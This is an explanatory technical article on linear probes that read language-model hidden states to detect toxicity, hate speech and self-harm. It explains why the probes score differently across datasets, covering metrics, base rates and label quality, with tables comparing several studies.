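# Why linear probes for toxic and hateful content score differently from one dataset to another

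## How a linear probe reads a language model's hidden states

A linear probe is a small classifier trained on the numbers a language model computes internally as it processes text. Training the probe doesn't change the model. To find insults in a comment section, for example, someone can run every comment through an existing model, record these numbers, and fit a classifier that uses them to predict whether human readers called the comment toxic. If the model is already running, the probe adds almost no computation.

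Alain and Bengio introduced the method for image classifiers in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). They compared their probes to thermometers because they can be placed at many points in a network without disturbing it. Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021), the standard review for language, traces the idea back to 2015 work on word vectors. Probes that sort film reviews into positive and negative usually score above 90%. Probes for toxic and hateful text score from about 80% to above 95%, depending on the dataset, and their scores can drop sharply on text from a different source.

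### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of *d* numbers) for each one. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer adds two things to a token's vector: the output of an attention step, which mixes in information from that token and the ones before it, and the output of a small feed-forward network, or MLP. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, write the update as

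$$h_t^{l} = h_t^{l-1} + \text{Attn}^{l}(x_t) + \text{MLP}^{l}(x_t)$$

where $h_t^{l}$ is the hidden state of token *t* at layer *l*. Attention runs only backwards, so the last token's hidden state can carry information about the whole text while the first token's cannot. The word "idiot" starts from the same vocabulary entry in "only an idiot would write this" and in "I felt like an idiot", but a few layers up its two hidden states differ, because the words before it differ. A list of forbidden words has no access to that difference, and a probe might.

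*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) uses a model with 28 layers and 2,048 numbers per hidden state. Even the hidden states for just the last token of a question, taken at the input and at every layer, contain 29 × 2,048 = 59,392 values.

### The probe

A linear probe takes one hidden state vector *h* and returns a probability:

$$p(\text{toxic}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

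The vector *w* holds one weight for each component of *h*, and *b* is a constant. The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The vector *w* defines a direction in the space of hidden states, called the probe direction, and a text's score measures how far its hidden state lies along it. The points where *w · h + b* = 0 form a flat boundary, called a hyperplane, with "toxic" on one side and "not toxic" on the other.

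To find *w* and *b*, one collects *n* texts with labels $y_i$ (1 for toxic, 0 for not), computes their hidden states, and minimises

$$J(w,b) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\big] + \frac{\lambda}{2n}\lVert w\rVert^2$$

This is logistic regression with L2 regularisation. *Exploring Concept Depth* (Jin, Yu and colleagues, 2024) fitted it separately at every layer of nine models. Confident mistakes add the most to the sum. A toxic comment adds about 0.11 when *p* = 0.9 and 2.30 when *p* = 0.1. The last term keeps the weights small.

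Training sets for probes can be very small. Wehner and Fritz (2025) used 500 examples per probe in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*. In a space of 2,048 dimensions, some hyperplane will almost always separate 500 points perfectly, even if their labels are random. A probe's accuracy therefore has to be measured on held-out examples to show whether it has learned a real pattern.

Fitting the probe is a convex problem, as Alain and Bengio point out, so the procedure cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. With the regularisation term, there is a single best *w*. Two people who use the same hidden states, labels and λ will therefore get the same probe, and if the probe's scores differ between datasets, the cause lies in the data.

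Some authors also use the word "probe" for much larger classifiers. Those in *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) have 12.6 million parameters, while a linear probe on a hidden state of 2,048 numbers has 2,049.

### One comment from text to verdict

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used what is now the usual method to train an early toxicity probe. It ran 561,808 online comments from the Jigsaw collection, each labeled toxic or non-toxic, through GPT-2, a small older language model. The paper then averaged the last layer's hidden states over all tokens in each comment and fitted a linear probe to these averages, using 90% of the comments for training and 10% for validation.

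A tokenizer might split the comment "Only an idiot would write this." into seven tokens, counting the full stop. The model processes them in one pass, which yields seven hidden states at the chosen layer. Pooling reduces these seven vectors to one, either by averaging them or, just as commonly, by keeping only the last token's vector. Many pipelines then rescale each component to mean 0 and variance 1, using the training data's statistics.

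For simplicity, suppose the vector *h* has only three components, (0.9, 0.4, 1.1), and that training gave the weights *w* = (1.2, −0.5, 0.8) and the bias *b* = −0.6. Then *w · h* = 1.08 − 0.20 + 0.88 = 1.76, adding *b* gives 1.16, and the sigmoid of 1.16 is about 0.76. The probe therefore classifies the comment as toxic at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.8.

Wehner and Fritz chose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy on only 50 held-out examples. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) warns that a threshold set on one dataset does not carry over to another, and tells users to recalibrate.

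### Accuracy, AUC and macro-F1

Accuracy is the share of comments a probe classifies correctly. If 80 of 1,000 comments are toxic, the base rate is 8%. A probe that catches 50 of the 80 and wrongly flags 40 of the 920 harmless ones is right on 50 + 880 = 930 comments, so its accuracy is 93%. That is only one percentage point higher than the accuracy of a program that never flags anything.

Macro-F1 exposes the difference. For one class, F1 combines precision (how many of the flagged comments deserved it) with recall (how many of the toxic comments the probe caught):

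$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

For the toxic class, precision is 50/90 and recall is 50/80, so F1 is 0.59. The same calculation gives 0.96 for the harmless class. Macro-F1 is the average of the two, 0.77. The program that never flags anything has an F1 of 0 on the toxic class and 0.96 on the harmless class, so its macro-F1 is 0.48.

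Unlike both of these measures, AUC does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a random toxic text scores above a random harmless one. Suppose three toxic comments score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four harmless ones score 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The toxic comment scores higher in 10 of the 12 toxic-harmless pairs, so AUC is 10/12, or 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a value below that means the probe scores harmless texts above toxic ones more often than the reverse.

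Halving all seven scores leaves AUC at 0.83, but the probe then flags nothing at a threshold of 0.5. A probe can keep its AUC on new data and still be useless until someone resets the threshold. For this reason, David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, report both AUC and the share of malicious inputs that a probe catches while wrongly flagging at most 1% of harmless ones.

### Toxicity, hate speech and sentiment

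| Label | What it covers | Mild example |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Whether a text expresses a positive or a negative opinion | "The soup was cold and the service slow." (negative) |
| Toxicity | Rude, abusive or threatening language likely to drive people out of a discussion, whoever its target is | "Only an idiot would write this." |
| Hate speech | Language that attacks or demeans people for belonging to a group | "Women are too stupid to vote." |
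| Implicit hate | Hate speech without slurs or abusive words, carried by stereotype, insinuation or irony | "Immigrants moved in next door, so I bought a second lock." |

A text can belong to one of these categories and not another. The complaint about the soup is negative but civil. The remark about the lock contains no rude word, so a reader who checks only for rudeness would not flag it, but a reader who checks for hate might.

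Datasets define toxic and hateful content differently. *Fine-Grained Detoxification via Instance-Level Prefixes for Large Language Models* (2024) treats toxicity as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language and has a separate question for attacks on someone's identity. The SBIC dataset's "offensive" label is broader and covers any offensive content, from curse words and sexual material to racism, according to *Toxicity Detection with Generative Prompt-based Inference* (2022). Yet *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (2025) includes SBIC among the four datasets it uses to train and score its classifiers. A probe trained on SBIC's "offensive" label learns something different from a probe trained on another dataset's "hateful" label, even if both probes are given the same name.

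Even people can find single examples hard to label. Jin and colleagues print two tweets from HateEval, a hate-speech dataset. One, labelled "not hate", gives a figure for the money that labour migrants send to Ukraine. In the other, labelled "hate", the writer discusses who holds papers from before 1971 and remarks that slum dwellers would struggle to produce any. Neither tweet contains an abusive word, and many careful readers would dispute the second label. Film reviews rarely pose this problem because reviewers usually state outright whether they liked the film.

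### Three meanings of "depends on the dataset"

People use the phrase for three separate findings, and each calls for a different response.

A probe's in-dataset accuracy, measured by training and testing it on the same dataset, differs between datasets. *Safety Beyond the Interface* measured it on three safety benchmarks and got F1 scores of 99%, 83% and 84% from the same model and the same kind of probe. In Belinkov's notation, a probing score is a function of the probe, the model, the model's training data and the probing dataset, so scores can differ even when only the probing dataset changes. He remarked in 2021 that researchers had hardly studied the probing dataset. No single score can therefore serve as a pass mark for detectors on every dataset. A score of 80% may be good if the dataset consists of ambiguous tweets, while 95% may only reflect an easy dataset.

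**A probe trained on one dataset can fail on another.** This is a concern for anyone who plans to deploy a probe, since live traffic is always a new dataset. Wang and colleagues trained probes to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones. Their probe for Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, correctly classified 99.5% of held-out prompts from its training sources, but only 29% of the malicious prompts in HarmBench, which was not in its training data.

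**Probes trained on different datasets learn different directions.** The cosine between two probe directions is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual interpretation, that a cosine well below 1 means the directions are genuinely different. This matters to anyone who wants to treat *w* as "the toxicity direction", for instance by subtracting it from the hidden states to make a model politer.

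But cosines can come out low for dull reasons. Wehner and Fritz found low cosines between toxicity probes that they had trained on separate portions of the same comment collection. Even the fitting method matters. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026), two ways of fitting a direction for harmful intent, with the same layer and pooling, gave results 73 degrees apart on average over 12 models, a cosine of about 0.29. (A random direction sat at 88 degrees, so the two did share something.)

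Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, explain much of this. Hidden states vary a lot along a few directions and barely at all along the rest; in their 8,192-dimensional data fewer than 100 dimensions did most of the work. Two probes can disagree wildly along the idle dimensions without this changing a single verdict. They therefore weight the cosine by Σ, the covariance of the hidden states in the test data:

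$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

This is the correlation between the two probes' scores on that data. It accounted for 98% of the variation in how well a probe from one dataset worked on another, compared with 56% for the plain cosine. Those probes separated true statements from false ones, so the exact figure may not hold for toxicity, but the argument about idle dimensions is general.

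The same experiments also show that probes can transfer poorly between datasets even when the datasets share a direction. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements did little better than chance at detecting a model that told users what they wanted to hear. But a single probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one of them, so there was a shared direction that training on one dataset had missed.

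### What a high score shows

A high held-out score shows that a linear rule can predict the label from the hidden state on texts like those in the test set, though people often read much more into it. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* states that accuracy well above the baseline implies that a hyperplane separates the two classes at that layer.

A linear probe can score well even when the model hasn't learned the concept being probed. Alain and Bengio put probes on an untrained image network for handwritten digits and found that the random layers alone cut the test error from 8% to 2%. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) prove more generally that a random transformation with enough outputs lets a linear probe recover almost any smooth property of its input. Researchers therefore need to compare a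 probe's score with a baseline, such as the score of the same probe on an untrained copy of the model.

A probe's score also does not show that the model uses the information the probe reads. Belinkov compares two experiments on this. Giulianelli and colleagues (2018) used a probe to adjust a model's internal states, and the model got better at difficult cases of subject-verb agreement. Elazar and colleagues (2021) removed properties that probes could read very well and found that the model's word predictions did not necessarily suffer much. This matters a great deal to someone who wants to change the model's behaviour through the probe, but hardly matters to a moderator, who needs correct flags even if the model ignores the direction the probe uses.

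The worst mistake with a probe for harmful content is to assume that it responds to the intended concept, because a probe can learn any feature that correlates with the label. If the toxic comments in a dataset came from a gaming forum and the clean ones from a newspaper, a probe can score very well by detecting gaming slang. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* reports that probes for harmful requests flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. David and Fomin added a short instruction after each input asking the model to classify it, and applied their probe to the hidden state at the end of that instruction. Detection on unfamiliar datasets improved, but on two of their three models the meaningless class names "A" and "B" helped as much as "malicious" and "benign", so they do not claim that their probe detects actual harmfulness.

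## What accuracy probes reach on sentiment, toxicity and hate-speech datasets

Toxicity and sentiment scores from different papers are hard to compare because the papers usually differ in model, layer, pooling and metric as well as dataset. Studies that ran one procedure on several datasets give better evidence. In one study, probes for hateful tweets score about ten percentage points below probes for sentiment in film reviews. But probes for toxic comments can score as high as the film-review probes, and scores on two datasets for the same kind of harmful content can differ as much as scores for hate and sentiment.

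### Hateful tweets and film reviews

Jin and colleagues tested nine open models from 2023 and early 2024, so their scores don't cover newer models. Two are Google's Gemma models, two are Meta's LLaMA-2 models and five are Alibaba's Qwen models, with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters. Of the nine datasets, three contain factual statements and two contain reasoning puzzles. The study classes the other four as emotion: STSA (6,920 film reviews), IMDb (2,000 film reviews), Sarcasm (news headlines) and HateEval (6,000 tweets, some of them hateful). The researchers trained each layer's probe on 80% of the texts and tested it on the other 20%.

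Each text was also followed by a task instruction, such as an instruction to say whether a tweet presents hate speech or whether a review is positive or negative. The model may therefore have started working out an answer before the probe read its hidden state, and a probe on bare tweets could well score lower. The instructions also weren't equally helpful, since the one for sarcasm defines the term and the one for hate speech doesn't.

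For LLaMA-2-13B, which has 40 layers, the probes reached these accuracies:

| Depth | HateEval | STSA | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 71.9% | 69.7% | 73.2% |
| A quarter of the way up | 83.2% | 93.0% | 94.2% |
| Halfway | 83.9% | 93.9% | 94.5% |
| Last layer | 83.5% | 93.5% | 94.6% |

At the first layer, where the model has barely begun to combine words, probes classify hate speech about as accurately as sentiment. With test sets of 400 to 1,384 texts, the small differences between datasets could be chance. Halfway through the layers, accuracy has risen 24 points on STSA and 21 on IMDb but only 12 on HateEval, with most of the gain coming in the first ten layers. The resulting ten-point gap is far too large to be chance, which can shift a score on 1,200 test tweets by about two points.

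The other LLaMA-2 model and the two Gemma models show the same gap. At the last layer, these four models score between 80.3% and 83.5% on HateEval and between 89.5% and 94.6% on the two review datasets. AUC, which does not depend on a threshold, is also lower on HateEval, so the lower accuracy does not come from a badly placed threshold. For LLaMA-2-13B at half depth, AUC is 0.920 on HateEval and 0.984 on both STSA and IMDb.

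Jin and colleagues wanted to test an idea they call concept depth, which is that simple concepts become readable in early layers and complex ones only in deeper layers. They mark two places on each accuracy curve. The jumping point is the first layer where accuracy is at least 1.1 times that of the layer before, and the converging point is where the curve levels off. (Their printed formula for the converging point picks the deepest layer at which accuracy changes by less than 3%. On a flat curve that is simply the last layer, which is hard to square with the early convergence they report.)

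HateEval only partly fits this scheme. The study classes it as easy, and its curve levels off early as expected, but at a much lower accuracy than the film reviews. The datasets that the study classes as complex behave differently. On StrategyQA, whose questions need several steps of reasoning, the LLaMA-2-13B probe rises from 56.7% to 76.3% at half depth, then falls to 69.3% at the last layer. On HateEval, accuracy barely changes across the upper three quarters of the model, so probing a deeper layer is unlikely to close the gap. More likely, the tweets lack the context needed to judge them, or the labels are unreliable.

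Indirect language can't be the whole explanation. On Sarcasm, where the intended meaning is often the opposite of the literal one, the same model's probe reaches 93.6% at half depth. (Sarcastic headlines may also give themselves away by their style, in which case the probe needn't understand any sarcasm.)

In a separate experiment in the study, three newer chat models, LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2-7B-Instruct, answered yes or no for each text, without probes. Their average accuracy was 76.3% on HateEval, 91.2% on STSA and 93.8% on IMDb. Probe accuracy follows the same order, so the differences in difficulty are not specific to linear classifiers.

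On IMDb, the older LLaMA-2-13B with a probe does about as well as the three chat models, which all score around 94%. On HateEval it scores 83.9%, against 73.0% to 79.5% for the chat models. One plausible reason is that the probe learned what this dataset's annotators counted as hate from 4,800 labelled tweets, while the chat models relied on what they had already learned about hate speech. Such labels would help less on IMDb, since almost everyone agrees on what a positive film review is.

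Two results show that accuracy alone can be misleading. On STSA, the probe at a quarter of the depth of LLaMA-2-7B has an accuracy of 51.3%, about chance, but an AUC of 0.913, which means it ranked the reviews well. Its F1 of 0.676 is about what a probe gets by calling nearly every review positive, so its threshold was useless. On CommonClaim, a dataset of true and false statements, the first-layer probe for LLaMA-2-13B has an accuracy of 74.1% but an F1 of only 0.034, because it almost never predicted the rarer class.

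The researchers also tested the effect of small disturbances, but only with Gemma-2B on STSA and Sarcasm. Accuracy rose more slowly from layer to layer when they put a random string such as "aaa" in front of each text, or when they stored the model's weights in 8 bits. Storing the weights in 16 bits instead of 32 made little difference. A 16-bit model is therefore probably fine for building a probe, but using an 8-bit model requires more care.

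### Toxic comments can look as easy as film reviews

From HateEval alone one might conclude that harmful content is simply harder to read from hidden states than sentiment. Probes on the Jigsaw comments point the other way. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, studied how a fine-tuning method called DPO makes language models less toxic, and for that they needed a toxicity direction in each of four models. They trained their probes on the Jigsaw comments with the recipe from the worked example in the previous section. The probes reached these accuracies on held-out comments:

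| Model | Accuracy on Jigsaw |
|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 96.1% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 95.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 91.0% |

People expect scores like these on film reviews, but the order of the models is strange. Jin and colleagues found that larger models in a family generally reach higher peak accuracy, yet here GPT-2 Medium, an old model with 355 million parameters, beats Llama-3.1-8B by three points. With about 56,000 held-out comments, a difference of that size isn't chance. It may come from some detail of the fit, such as how well the probe training suited each model's hidden states, since it seems unlikely that GPT-2 represents toxicity better.

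Yang and colleagues do not list the share of toxic comments beside their scores. If 9% of the comments were toxic, a classifier that never flagged anything would match the Mistral probe's 91.0%.

The effect of the probe directions on the models' output is further evidence that they are related to toxicity. Yang and colleagues subtracted a multiple of each probe direction from the final-layer hidden states while the model was generating text. They rated the toxicity of the output from 0 to 1 with Detoxify, a separate classifier. The average rating fell from 0.507 to 0.350 for Mistral and from 0.496 to 0.335 for Llama.

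For GPT-2, Gemma and Mistral, most of the vocabulary entries closest to each probe direction are swear words. This suggests why Jigsaw might be easy. If much of the toxicity in its comments is open abuse, the vocabulary alone can separate many of the toxic comments from the rest. The two HateEval tweets quoted in the previous section contain no such words.

The Jigsaw figures show that probes for harmful content can score above 84%. We can't conclude from them that toxicity is exactly as easy to detect as sentiment, because no sentiment dataset went through the same procedure.

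### Five datasets and one 2024 chat model

In *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026) used the same pipeline to classify sentiment and harmful content. Companies often run a separate guard model, which classifies content as safe or unsafe, alongside the language model that answers users. Meyoyan and Del Corro wanted to replace the guard model with a small classifier on the hidden states that the answering model already computes. They ran most of their tests on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

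The two safety datasets cover more than insults. ToxicChat has 10,166 prompts that people sent to chatbots, and its toxic class includes jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model out of its safety rules. WildGuardMix has about 89,000 examples, some of them synthetic, on topics from violence and hate to self-harm and privacy. The sentiment and emotion datasets are IMDB, which contains film reviews, SST-2, which contains short review snippets, and Emotion, where the classifier must choose among several emotions.

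Meyoyan and Del Corro compared three classifiers, of which only direct pooling comes close to a linear probe. It takes the average or maximum of the hidden states, first over tokens and then over layers, and passes the result to a linear classifier with about 3,000 weights (18,000 for the Emotion dataset). The other two classifiers learn which tokens and layers to attend to, one with about 100,000 parameters and the other with 35 million.

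| Dataset | Metric | Direct pooling | 100,000 parameters | 35 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | F1 | 73.5% | 80.5% | 84.5% |
| WildGuardMix | F1 | 82.8% | 86.0% | 88.6% |
| IMDB | Accuracy | 94.1% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| SST-2 | Accuracy | 92.3% | 94.4% | 95.4% |
| Emotion | Accuracy | 69.2% | 84.6% | 87.7% |

It is tempting to read the direct-pooling column as proof that toxic prompts are 20 points harder than film reviews. But the metric changes halfway down the table. For the largest classifier, Meyoyan and Del Corro published several metrics side by side on two of the datasets:

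| Dataset | Accuracy | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 96.1% | 84.5% | 0.981 |
| SST-2 | 95.4% | 95.3% | 0.992 |

Toxic prompts are slightly easier to classify than film reviews by accuracy, but slightly harder by AUC and 11 points harder by F1, even though all three metrics score the same classifier on the same texts. The metrics disagree mostly because only a small share of ToxicChat prompts are toxic. A claim that a probe "reaches 96% on toxicity" or "only reaches 84%" is therefore hard to interpret unless it names the metric.

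Going from direct pooling to the largest classifier adds 1 point on IMDB and 3 on SST-2, but 6 on WildGuardMix, 11 on ToxicChat and 18 on Emotion. Crude averaging therefore preserves the opinion in a film review but loses a good part of what marks a prompt as toxic. So part of the gap between a simple probe's sentiment and toxicity scores comes from the probe itself. This weakness isn't specific to harmful content, since the biggest gain is on Emotion, which has nothing to do with harm.

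Changing the language model affected scores less. Meyoyan and Del Corro repeated the ToxicChat test on two larger models from 2025, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B. Direct pooling scored 77.4% and 73.2% respectively, compared with 73.5% on the Llama model. All three models use only about 3 billion parameters per token, so the experiment provides little evidence about models that do much more computation per token.

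On ToxicChat, direct pooling scores nine points below ToxicChat-T5, a 780-million-parameter classifier trained for this dataset, which has an F1 of 82.2%. The largest dedicated classifier scores two points above ToxicChat-T5. On WildGuardMix, the 7-billion-parameter guard model WildGuard reaches 88.9%, six points above direct pooling. On IMDB, direct pooling comes within two points of every dedicated classifier in the comparison. It also scores far above the 77.6% accuracy of the same Llama model when prompted to classify the text without examples.

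### Different scores for the same kind of content

A gap between hate and sentiment scores is expected because the concepts differ, but scores also vary a surprising amount between datasets that cover roughly the same concept.

*Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* compares four hate-speech datasets. The Implicit Hate Corpus (IHC) contains tweets from US extremist groups' accounts. The researchers removed the explicitly hateful tweets, so a classifier has to separate implicit hate from harmless tweets. SBIC contains social media posts, and the researchers count those with its broad "offensive" label as hate. DynaHate contains examples that people wrote to fool a classifier. ToxiGen contains machine-generated statements about 13 minority groups.

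The study uses four embedding models, which are language models adapted to turn a text into a single vector. In one setup the model stays frozen and only a small classifier on top learns. In the other, all or part of the model itself is fine-tuned for the task. The paper calls the frozen setup linear probing, but its classifier is a network with two layers and a non-linear step in between. A true linear probe would probably do about as well or slightly worse. The macro-F1 scores, each an average over five runs, are as follows:

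| Model | IHC, frozen | IHC, fine-tuned | SBIC, frozen | SBIC, fine-tuned | DynaHate, fine-tuned | ToxiGen, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E5 (0.56 billion parameters) | 72.8% | 79.6% | 80.9% | 86.7% | 86.2% | 82.4% |
| Stella (1.5 billion) | 79.2% | 79.7% | 85.7% | 86.8% | 89.1% | 87.5% |
| Jasper (2 billion) | 78.3% | 81.7% | 85.4% | 86.9% | 88.9% | 87.5% |
| NV-Embed (7 billion) | 79.8% | 81.2% | 85.6% | 87.0% | 90.4% | 86.7% |

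When frozen, every model scores 6 to 8 points higher on SBIC than on IHC, though both datasets are standard benchmarks for implicit hate. A paper that tested only on SBIC would make hate-speech probes look clearly better than a paper that tested only on IHC, even if the probes did not differ.

If frozen models scored badly because their hidden states were unsuited to the task, fine-tuning should fix much of the problem. It adds 6 to 7 points for E5, the smallest model, but only 0.5 to 3.4 points for the other three, and IHC remains the hardest dataset for all four. The same paper lists IHC results from a dozen or so other systems, including some with elaborate training methods made for implicit hate and some that fine-tune Llama, Gemma or Qwen chat models. Nearly all of them score between 77% and 82%. Since so many methods get similar scores, the dataset is the most likely reason for the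 limit. The researchers looked through tweets that their classifiers confidently got wrong and found some that depend on background knowledge and others whose labels they think are wrong.

A dataset's reputation for difficulty doesn't reliably predict how a probe will score on it. People wrote DynaHate's examples to fool RoBERTa, an older model, yet three of the four models get their highest fine-tuned score on this dataset. Its examples evidently aren't hard for newer models that have about 25,000 of them to train on.

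Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros (2026), in *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models*, found an even larger spread, and they used true linear probes. Self-harm is neither toxicity nor hate, but it is something that moderators want to detect, and the experiment is unusually clean. The researchers took the last token's hidden state at every layer of four small chat models and fitted a logistic probe to posts from two datasets, X-Sensitive and SH-Detection. Half of the posts in each sample were about self-harm. They split the posts into five parts, trained on four, tested on the fifth, and rotated until each part had served as the test set. The best layer for each model gave these AUC values:

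| Model | X-Sensitive | SH-Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.703 | 0.923 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.808 | 0.952 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 0.804 | 0.972 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.817 | 0.969 |

Each model's score differs between the two datasets by 0.14 to 0.22, although the paper's conclusion gives the range as 0.12 to 0.17. By either range, the gap is larger than the difference between any two models on the same dataset, which is at most 0.11, on X-Sensitive.

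The samples are small, with 400 posts from X-Sensitive and 600 from SH-Detection. The reported scores are also slightly inflated because the same scores were used to pick the best layer. Neither problem comes close to explaining a gap of 0.14.

Self-harm posts were much harder to detect in X-Sensitive than in SH-Detection, although the choice of harmless posts should have made them easier to tell apart. The harmless posts from X-Sensitive were free of every sensitive category in the dataset, including profanity, sex and drugs, while those from SH-Detection only had to lack the self-harm label. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros suspect that X-Sensitive contains more figurative language and that SH-Detection has cleaner labels. The errors on X-Sensitive fit the first explanation. Probes mostly missed self-harm posts that used metaphors, discussed law or news, or referred to pop culture. They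 wrongly flagged posts that campaigned for mental health, began with a content warning or described someone else's crisis.

### Which scores can be compared

The next table lists the main figures with the base rate, which for the sentiment datasets is the share of positive reviews. An asterisk marks a base rate calculated from published scores.

| Study | Model and classifier | Dataset | Metric | Score | Base rate |
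|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | LLaMA-2-13B at half depth, linear probe | HateEval | Accuracy | 83.9% | 41–57%* |
| | | STSA | Accuracy | 93.9% | about 50% |
| | | IMDb | Accuracy | 94.5% | 47–53%* |
| Yang and colleagues | Four models, linear probe | Jigsaw | Accuracy | 91.0–96.1% | not listed with the scores |
| Meyoyan and Del Corro | Llama-3.2-3B, direct pooling | ToxicChat | F1 | 73.5% | 11–14%* |
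| | | WildGuardMix | F1 | 82.8% | not given |
| | | IMDB | Accuracy | 94.1% | 50% |
| | | SST-2 | Accuracy | 92.3% | 47–51%* |
| | | Emotion | Accuracy | 69.2% | more than two classes |
| *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* | NV-Embed, frozen, two-layer classifier | IHC | Macro-F1 | 79.8% | 29% |
| | | SBIC | Macro-F1 | 85.6% | 54% |
| | NV-Embed, fine-tuned (not a probe) | DynaHate | Macro-F1 | 90.4% | 54% |
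| | | ToxiGen | Macro-F1 | 86.7% | 38% |
| Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros | Four models, linear probe | X-Sensitive | AUC | 0.70–0.82 | 50% |
| | | SH-Detection | AUC | 0.92–0.97 | 50% |

The calculation behind the asterisks is useful for any paper that gives accuracy *A* and the F1 of the positive class but leaves out the base rate. The share of all texts that are correctly flagged positives is

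$$t = \frac{F_1\,(1-A)}{2\,(1-F_1)}$$

and the base rate must lie between *t* and *t* + (1 − *A*), depending on how many of the errors are missed positives. For ToxicChat, the largest classifier's accuracy of 96.13% and F1 of 84.51% give *t* = 0.106, so between 10.6% and 14.4% of the test prompts are toxic.

The two self-harm rows are the safest to compare because their models, probe, metric and base rate all match. The three rows from Jin and colleagues are nearly as safe to compare, and so are IMDB and SST-2 under direct pooling. IHC and SBIC share a model and a metric but have different base rates, which could explain a small part of their gap.

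F1 scores on ToxicChat and WildGuardMix are hard to compare because F1 depends heavily on the base rate. A program that flags everything gets 0.67 on a balanced dataset but only about 0.2 on ToxicChat. A lower F1 on ToxicChat therefore doesn't show that its toxic prompts are harder to recognise.

Comparisons across studies are mostly uninformative, with film reviews as a partial exception. Probes reach 94.5% on IMDb in one study and 94.1% in another, although the two used different models, layers and pooling. A new probe that gets only 85% on film reviews probably has a bug. Harmful content has no such reference value, so it is best to compare a new result with one on the same dataset using the same metric. For example, a macro-F1 of 80% on IHC is within two points of the best fine-tuned model in the table, but on SBIC it would be about six points below what a frozen model of moderate size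 can reach.

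## Checking the labels and the class balance before reading a score

Fine-tuning whole models barely raised scores on the Implicit Hate Corpus, so the dataset itself probably limits them. Film-review datasets, by contrast, were built in ways that make high scores likely. A probe's score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the annotators had to decide, how often their labels are wrong, how many texts carry the positive label, and which texts the dataset's makers threw away.

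### Where the labels come from

Six datasets that often appear in work on harmful text got their labels in quite different ways:

| Dataset | Texts | What the positive label means | Who or what assigned it |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateEval | Tweets | Hate speech against women or immigrants | Crowd workers and two experts |
| Civil Comments (Jigsaw) | Comments on news sites | Rude or disrespectful enough to make someone leave | Crowd workers, usually four or six per comment |
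| SBIC | Social media posts | Offensive in any way | Crowd workers |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | Tweets from US extremist groups' accounts | Hateful without open abuse | Crowd workers |
| ToxiGen | Statements that GPT-3 wrote about 13 minority groups | Harmful to the group | Mostly the prompt that produced the statement; people checked a small share |
| RealToxicityPrompts | Openings of sentences from web pages | High toxicity score | The Perspective API, an automatic toxicity scorer |

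Basile, Bosco and colleagues (2019) built HateEval, spelled HatEval in their paper *SemEval-2019 Task 5*, for a competition. They collected tweets by watching the accounts of likely victims, downloading the histories of known haters, and searching for keywords such as "migrant", "refugee" and "bitch". At least three crowd workers judged each tweet using written guidelines, and then two experts judged it. The final label is the majority among the crowd's verdict and the two experts' judgments, so the experts can overrule the crowd if they agree. For the English hate label, the crowdsourcing platform reported an average confidence of 0.83. That figure combines agreement between workers with each worker's reliability, so it can't be read as an error rate of 17%.

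In Civil Comments, up to ten people rated each comment on a scale from "Not Toxic" to "Very Toxic", and the original label is the fraction who considered it toxic, according to *Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Interpretable Models and Social Learning* (2024). Most comments had only four or six raters, according to *An Empirical Investigation of Learning from Biased Toxicity Labels* (2021). For a large majority of comments, every rater voted "non-toxic", and very few comments got a unanimous "toxic".

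The name "Jigsaw" can refer to Civil Comments, which Jigsaw released for a competition on unintended bias, or to the comments from Jigsaw's earlier toxic-comment competition. Scores reported as "accuracy on Jigsaw" in two papers may therefore be based on different comments with different labels.

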